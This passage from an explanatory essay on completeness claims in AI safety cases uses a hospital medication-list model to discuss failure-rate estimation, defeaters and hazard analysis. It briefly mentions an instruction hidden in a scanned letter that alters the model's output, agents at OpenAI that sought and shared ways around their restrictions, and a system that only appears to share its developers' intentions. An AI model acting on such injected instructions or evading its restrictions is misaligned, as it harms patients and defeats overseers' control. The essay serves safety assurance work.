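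The people or software doing the sorting also need to be consistent. Li and colleagues had pairs of people label the same failures independently. For GitHub records, kappa was 0.71 when they only had to decide whether the agent or its surroundings were at fault, but 0.65 when they had to choose among the 65 types. Agreement on the literature records didn't decline as steadily. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem with language models, which sometimes recognised broad categories of failure but were especially weak at detailed ones. Labelling mistakes distort *f*₁ more than the counts of common kinds. A single mislabelled draft has almost no effect on the count for a kind seen 60 times, but it can create or remove a kind seen once.

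### When future faults differ from past ones

The Good–Turing estimate also assumes that each fault is an independent draw and that future faults come from the same source as past ones. For the hospital, this means assuming that drafts don't fail in batches, that the patient mix and doctors' use of the model stay stable, and that the model doesn't change.

Failures of AI systems often come in clusters. Of the 467 GitHub reports in which Li and colleagues found failures, 301 contained more than one. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* gives another example from tests of self-driving cars in California. After adjusting for mileage and trend, the monthly number of times that Waymo's cars left autonomous mode varied about twice as much as it would if the events were independent. For Pony AI, the number varied about three times as much as it would under independence, but for two other companies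 it varied only about 10% more than that baseline.

If the hospital's faults are clustered, they provide less evidence than 200 independent faults would. Suppose all 20 drafts that listed a drug twice came from one faulty table of drug names, which the hospital corrected the next day. The team might reasonably count them as one event. It would then have 181 faults and seven kinds seen once, which raises the estimate from 3% to 3.9%.

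New users can have a much larger effect. Suppose the hospital opens a children's ward, where doctors calculate doses from body weight. If the ward produces 10% of next year's faults and half of those are new kinds, then unseen kinds make up 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 50% = 7.7% of all faults, more than twice the estimate. The team could not have predicted this from the 10,000 test drafts, because they contain no information about that ward.

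Updates raise the same difficulty. A new version of the model may stop making the old mistakes and start making others, and its developer may not know which. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* holds that evidence about reliability expires when the model, its documents or its tools change. A cautious hospital would therefore restart the count after each update. It could still use the old list for testing, since a kind of failure that has occurred once may well occur again.

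The assumption of random draws does not hold when someone is trying to cause a failure. Suppose an instruction hidden in a scanned letter can make the model add a drug to the list. In ordinary use, the chance of such a letter is practically zero, so the method would count this failure as negligible. But an attacker who discovers the trick can use it every day. Agents that search for ways around their restrictions cause a similar problem. At OpenAI in July 2026, the agents shared what they found with one another, so once one agent had found a weakness, others were much more likely to use it.

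Even in a stable hospital with no attackers, the team can count only the faults it can detect. A draft that faithfully copies an outdated record, for example, is not among the 200. The figure of 6 in 10,000 therefore leaves out every kind of failure that the comparison cannot reveal, and the hospital's safeguards may also be least able to catch those failures.

The estimate also doesn't measure severity. The 6 drafts in 10,000 might all list a vitamin twice, or one of them might contain an error that kills a patient. A fatal error that occurs in one draft in 50,000 has an 82% chance of not appearing in a test of 10,000 drafts. It would add only 0.2 drafts per 10,000 to the total for unseen kinds of error, but a hospital that produces 50,000 drafts a year should expect it about once a year.

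## Wording and reviewing the completeness claim

Once a hospital has a worksheet, a list of observed failures and an estimate of what the list misses, it still has to put its conclusion into words. "The analysis identified all failure modes" could mean at least four things, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Meaning for the medication-list model | Evidence needed | What a safety case can conclude |
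|---|---|---|---|
| Category claim | Every departure from the function statement fits a row of the worksheet | The function statement and the definitions of the rows | The worksheet has a place for every failure |
| Vocabulary claim | Every difference between a draft and the verified record is one of five named kinds | A check of every case the record format can express, and software that accepts nothing else from the model | The list omits no failure that the format can express |
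| Search claim | Three pharmacists and an engineer followed a written procedure for two weeks and found no further kinds of failure | Records of who searched, how and for how long, and of how well they find known failures | A search of that quality found nothing more |
| Rate claim | At most 13 in 10,000 drafts contain a kind of fault that is not on the list, for adult patients, until the model changes | A random sample of drafts from the same use, sorted by a rule that the team fixed beforehand | Unlisted failures add no more than a stated amount to the risk |

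The claims are ordered roughly by how much they tell a reviewer about the model, and none implies the next. The vocabulary claim rules out a sixth kind of difference, but a draft can still match a record that is out of date. The search claim only describes a two-week search by four people. The rate claim can be true of a short list that omits many failures, as long as those failures are rare.

Only the rate claim gives a number that a reviewer can compare with a risk threshold, and testing can't practically show that a rate is very low. To show with 95% confidence that an event happens less than once in *N* trials, a tester needs about 3*N* trials in which it never happens. To show that unlisted fatal errors occur in fewer than one draft in 100,000, the hospital would need about 300,000 drafts without one, which would take six years at 50,000 drafts a year. Buhl and colleagues give a sample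 threshold for catastrophes of 10⁻⁷ per year, which by the same rule would require about 30 million years of operation without one. A developer worried about catastrophes therefore can't rely on counting alone, and also needs to argue that what the system can do is limited.

### Where the argument goes wrong

Few developers would write that a category claim proves a rate claim. The substitution is easier to miss when a word such as "cover" changes its meaning partway through the argument:

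1. The four rows of the worksheet cover every possible failure of the model.
2. The team has examined all four rows and chosen a safeguard for each.
3. So the team has covered every possible failure. **(This step fails.)**
4. So failures that the team has not considered are too rare to matter.
5. So the model is safe enough to use.

In line 1, "cover" means that every failure has a row. In line 3, it means that someone has considered every failure and that a safeguard works against it. A draft that leaves out apixaban fits the row for erroneous content, whose safeguard is the hospital doctor's check. But the doctor may not notice that a drug is missing, and the team may never have considered that failure. In that case, lines 1 and 2 are true but line 3 is false.

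A reviewer can expose the problem by replacing the category names with their definitions. The argument becomes "every output is either right or wrong, so wrong outputs that we haven't considered are rare", and its conclusion doesn't follow from its premise.

To repair the argument, the developer can either show that each safeguard works against everything in its row, as a pressure limiter does, or drop line 3 and support line 4 directly with a rate claim and the sample behind it. Both repairs need facts about the model or its safeguards, which the row definitions don't contain.

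### Side claims and defeaters

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a way of writing safety cases that makes such steps explicit. They want every step to be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the claims beneath it are. A step that goes through a list of hazards therefore needs evidence that the list is complete and that the claim "distributes" over the list, so that dealing with each hazard separately deals with them all. A developer can easily forget the second requirement. For example, the car that reads speed signs may brake safely when only the limit or only the distance is wrong, but brake dangerously hard when both are.

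The developer writes each of these conditions as a side claim, an extra premise attached to the step, with its own evidence. In the hospital's argument, the side claim between lines 2 and 3 would be "the safeguard for each row works against every failure in that row". If the developer has no evidence yet, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a placeholder side claim, "something missing here", which stays in the document as a reminder and lets reviewers see that a premise has no evidence.

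They also judge evidence by how well it separates a claim from its opposite. One measure they describe is

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) ÷ (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)),

where P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true, and P(*e* | not *c*) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If *c* is the claim that the model is safe, the proof that the generic categories leave nothing out scores (1 − 1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.

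The measure is more informative for a search claim. If the list is complete, the searchers will certainly find nothing more. If they would also find nothing 60% of the time when the list has a serious gap, their report of "none found" scores (1 − 0.6) ÷ (1 + 0.6) = 0.25. If they would miss a gap only 10% of the time, it scores 0.82. The hospital could estimate their skill by removing some known kinds of failure from the list and asking a new team to search, though unknown failures may be harder to find than known ones. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer ratings such as "low" and "high" to exact numbers, but the developer must judge how good the search was even to give a rough rating.

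A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a claim. An undercutting defeater is a weakness in the evidence, such as a sample with no drafts about children when the claim covers the whole hospital. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. If a draft says the patient takes a drug that only the patient's mother takes, and the list of failures doesn't include that kind of error, that one draft rebuts the claim that the list is complete. It doesn't rebut a claim that at most 13 drafts in 10,000 contain an unlisted kind of failure. A developer who words the claim as a rate can therefore acknowledge an unlisted kind of failure without abandoning the safety case.

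For each defeater, the developer has to show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument, or openly accept it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The case claims that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day, but the evidence for this claim has a defeater. For illustration, the paper assumes that the remaining doubt is minor and concerns how quickly the monitoring works. It also notes that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to set their own thresholds for confidence. A reviewer can use the method to find the gap, but still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

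It also raises its own completeness question, because Bloomfield and Rushby accept a conclusion only when no credible doubt remains that would change it, and somebody has to search thoroughly for such doubts. Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, observe that this search has no agreed structure, and they sort real defeaters into seven broad categories to help standardise it. Reviewers can use the categories as prompts, but going through all seven still supports only a claim about what was searched, not a claim that every doubt was found.

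### What the 2021 templates accept as evidence

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning, under a contract with Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. They argue that a hazard analysis is complete and valid if suitably qualified people follow appropriate methods. Three of their six claims concern what goes into the analysis: the criteria for judging risk, the process and the staff. The other three concern its results, namely that it identifies all relevant scenarios, all credible causes and all potential controls.

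Bloomfield and colleagues suggest supporting "all relevant scenarios" with evidence that includes minutes of review meetings, simulation results, incident reports and an analysis of the conditions in which the system will operate. Most of this evidence supports a search claim, although "all" suggests something stronger. The word "credible" lets analysts leave out very unusual causes, but Bloomfield and colleagues require them to justify doing so.

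In their discussion of requirements, they say completeness is hard to claim with absolute assurance "except in trivial cases". Their table of defeaters for hazard analysis includes "Completeness of analysis is difficult to justify", with a broader range of experts and more simulation as the remedies. Both improve the search, but neither by itself gives the rate of what the search missed.

Buhl and colleagues hold that a safety case must ultimately argue that the system is safe enough, and that a claim to have used the best available techniques is only about the process. That seems right for the final conclusion, but claims about the search for failures can still help support it. When a failure is too rare for its rate to be estimated by counting, and too serious to wait for, a good search may be the best evidence available. The developer should then describe it as a search and record the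 possibility of missed failures as a residual doubt.

### How AI companies look for hazards

A search claim needs a process that someone can describe. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) looked for one in the leading AI companies' safety frameworks, the policies that explain how they will manage serious risks. He found expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. He argues that without such a method, nobody can be highly confident that a company has missed nothing significant.

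Mylius recommends STPA, in which analysts examine each command in a system for ways it could be unsafe. He applied it to a published sketch of a safety case and found technical, human and organisational causes of harm that an unstructured analysis might miss. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so his results don't show how much a company's own workshops miss. He accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. STPA most clearly helps reviewers, who can see which commands the analysts considered and trace each cause to the harm it could lead to.

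Companies may object to the cost. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in one of its services. According to the published account, finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But the pilot examined the reliability of a service, and a general-purpose AI model may be harder to analyse.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The median score for risk identification was 16%, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify unknown risks. The companies concentrated on categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Some of the researchers had helped design the benchmark, and the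 scores measure what companies had written by 2025, which may differ from what they do. Companies also revise their frameworks, so a reviewer should check the current version before relying on a score.

Someone has to decide which events count as hazardous before anyone can search for them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find this unsettled for advanced AI. Some researchers consider only catastrophes, which one definition puts at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a system that pursues the wrong goal becomes hazardous only when the damage reaches that level, and who should decide. The answer changes what "complete" means. A list of every route to a catastrophe could omit almost everything that worries the hospital, where a wrong medication list harms one patient at a time.

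Feakins and colleagues also sketch an argument that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. They base it on two hazardous events, given as examples: the system only appears to share its developers' intentions, or it helps someone make weapons of mass destruction. A developer who used the same structure in a real safety case would need a side claim, supported by evidence, that nothing else could lead to a catastrophe.

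The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly addresses where companies should look. Companies can sign it to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, and Stelling and colleagues report that signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management. According to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the EU emphasises four sources of risk:

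- what a model is capable of, such as carrying out cyberattacks
- what it tends to do, such as making things up
- its affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do
- "other systemic risk sources", such as its configuration and the context of use

Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies concentrate on capabilities and some tendencies, and give less systematic attention to affordances and context. This is a serious gap for functional analysis, because the same model is much easier to analyse when it can only fill in a form with four fields than when it can also send emails and delete files, although its capabilities are identical. The EU's four sources prompt companies to consider this difference. But the last source is a residual category, so a company that has written something under all four has not shown that its list of risks is complete.

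Ziosi and colleagues also recommend that a company's risk register record the scope, the assumptions, the methods used to identify risks, and every later change. A reviewer needs at least that information to judge a search claim.

### Rewriting the hospital's claim

Suppose the hospital's first draft of its safety case reads: "Our FMEA covers all failure modes of the medication-list model, and each has a safeguard." A reviewer can't tell which of the four claims this is, or what could prove it wrong. The hospital could replace it with the following:

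| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | This version of the model drafts lists for adult patients who go home from this hospital. A hospital doctor checks and signs every list. |
| List | A finished draft can differ from the verified record in five ways: a missing entry, an extra entry, or a wrong dose, route or frequency. We know of seven origins of extra entries, such as stopped drugs. We list absent and unfinished drafts separately. |
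| Residual category | Extra entries may have other origins. A draft may also match a record that is itself wrong or out of date, and we claim no rate for these errors. |
| Evidence | We compared 10,000 randomly chosen drafts with the verified record. We estimate that 6 in 10,000 drafts contain a kind of fault we have not seen, and the true figure could plausibly be as high as 13. |
| Withdrawal | We will withdraw this claim if 14 or more of the next 10,000 drafts contain an unlisted kind of fault, if a doctor signs a list with an unlisted fault that could kill, or if the model, the record format or the group of patients changes. |

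The new version is longer and has more caveats, but a reviewer can check every line. It contains a vocabulary claim about the five differences and a rate claim about unseen kinds of fault. It keeps both separate from the errors that the hospital cannot count.

The limit of 14 is a compromise, since a lower limit would detect a bad model sooner but cause more false alarms. If the true figure is 6 in 10,000, the hospital has about a 0.4% chance of reaching 14 by bad luck and withdrawing a sound claim. It has about the same chance of staying below 14 and keeping a false claim if the true figure is 26 in 10,000, twice the claimed maximum.

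These figures assume that faults occur independently, although one faulty table of drug names could produce 14 unlisted faults in an afternoon. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) use the term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is true enough for the decision at hand. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, they want developers to search for such simplifications and justify them. To justify assuming independence, the hospital would have to check whether the faults in its sample came in batches.

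If the hospital withdrew its claim after any unlisted fault that could kill, whether or not a doctor had signed the medication list, it would have an 86% chance of withdrawing within about ten weeks. At least two of the six faults that occurred only once could have been fatal: weekly methotrexate listed as daily, and a drug from the patient's allergy list. Applying the same estimate to those two alone suggests about two more potentially fatal drafts of unseen kinds in the next 10,000. If the hospital already expects such drafts, its safety case depends on the doctors who check them, so the withdrawal rule should test whether those checks work.

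### The same claim for a general-purpose agent

Now suppose the hospital wants to replace the model with a general-purpose agent that can search files, send messages and run programs for any member of staff. It can fill in only some parts of the claim:

| Part of the claim | What the hospital can write | What it cannot yet write |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The agent's version, its permissions and who may use it | The tasks that staff will give it, and the programs it will write for itself |
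| List | Named harms, such as altering a verified record, and failures that people have already seen | A finite vocabulary that includes everything the agent can do |
| Residual category | "Any other harmful action" | The worst harm that such an action could do |
| Evidence | A record of a systematic search, and results from test tasks | A rate for unlisted failures, because the test tasks are not a random sample of future use |
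| Withdrawal | A new version, wider permissions, or any contact with a forbidden system | An observation that would reveal harm nobody is monitoring for |

The gap in the residual category is the most serious. The hospital can tolerate some ignorance about the medication-list model because each draft concerns one patient and a doctor reads it. An agent that can run programs might damage thousands of records before anyone notices, so even a low rate of unlisted failures could be unacceptable.

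The hospital may also lack information that only the developer has. Barrett and colleagues found this problem when they worked through the example of a fictional robotics company that wanted to use a general-purpose AI agent to write its code. Such customers would benefit from a safety case for the model that they could include in their own safety cases, but the leading developers do not currently provide one. Without it, the hospital would find it hard to learn what the developer searched for.

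Developers can at least state when a claim expires. In a sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, and for further training that uses over 10% of the original training compute. The developer has to prepare a new case once improvements exceed these allowances.

### Narrow the use, contain the system or refuse the case

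When parts of the claim stay blank, a reviewer can ask the developer to narrow the deployment. Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for a system that people can use for anything, and suggest that developers may have to write safety cases for particular applications. With the medication-list model, for example, the hospital could fill in every part of its claim. But narrowing also limits the system's benefits. Buhl and colleagues point out that wider use, if the developer can show it is safe, benefits society as well as the developer. A safety case for a narrow application also fails if staff can easily use the system for something else.

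The developer could instead rely on safeguards that work for any output, such as access controls on the verified records, if there is evidence that the agent can't get around them. OpenAI had no such evidence for its isolated test environment in July 2026.

The case for refusal starts from the rule that reviewers should treat a system as unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. A developer who leaves "worst harm" blank has not done so. Bloomfield and colleagues also list not deploying the system as a possible response when nobody can show that the risk is tolerable.

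But a reviewer who insisted on a complete list would also have to refuse the medication-list model and almost every other complex system. Bloomfield and Rushby allow residual doubts as long as someone has examined them and consciously decided to accept them. Mylius adds that companies may deploy systems without a strong safety case anyway, and a systematic analysis would still give them a more accurate picture of the risk. That is a good reason to do the analysis, but it doesn't oblige a reviewer to approve the case.

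Whether a reviewer can accept an incomplete list of failures depends largely on how bad the worst unlisted one could be. Feakins and colleagues note that in a risk assessment that combines probability with severity, even a tiny chance of an existential catastrophe seems to make the severity infinite. They say a principle behind UK safety regulation eases this problem by letting an operator keep a risk when reducing it further would cost grossly more than the benefit. But a developer can't weigh cost against benefit without some idea of how bad the remaining failures could be. So a reviewer can reasonably accept an incomplete list when the worst unlisted failure would do limited harm and someone is likely to catch it. Otherwise the developer should narrow the system's use and permissions until it can state the worst case, or show that the containment holds whatever the system does. If the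 developer can do neither, the reviewer should reject the case.

A limited trial may help in between, and Bloomfield and colleagues suggest one for several of the doubts they list. A trial is suitable only if the worst failure possible during it is tolerable.

### A checklist for reviewers

1. Find every "all", "complete" and "comprehensive" in the safety case. Is each one a category, vocabulary, search or rate claim?
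2. Try to invent a failure that fits a row of the worksheet and gets past that row's safeguard.
3. Name something harmful that the analyst's vocabulary cannot express. Does the safety case deal with it elsewhere?
4. Who searched for failures, by what method and for how long? How many known failures did they find when someone tested them?
5. Did the team decide what counts as the same kind of failure before it counted? Does its sample match the intended use?
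6. What is the worst failure that the residual category could contain, and what would stop it?
7. Who has accepted each remaining doubt, and why?
8. What observation would make the developer withdraw the claim, and who is looking for it?
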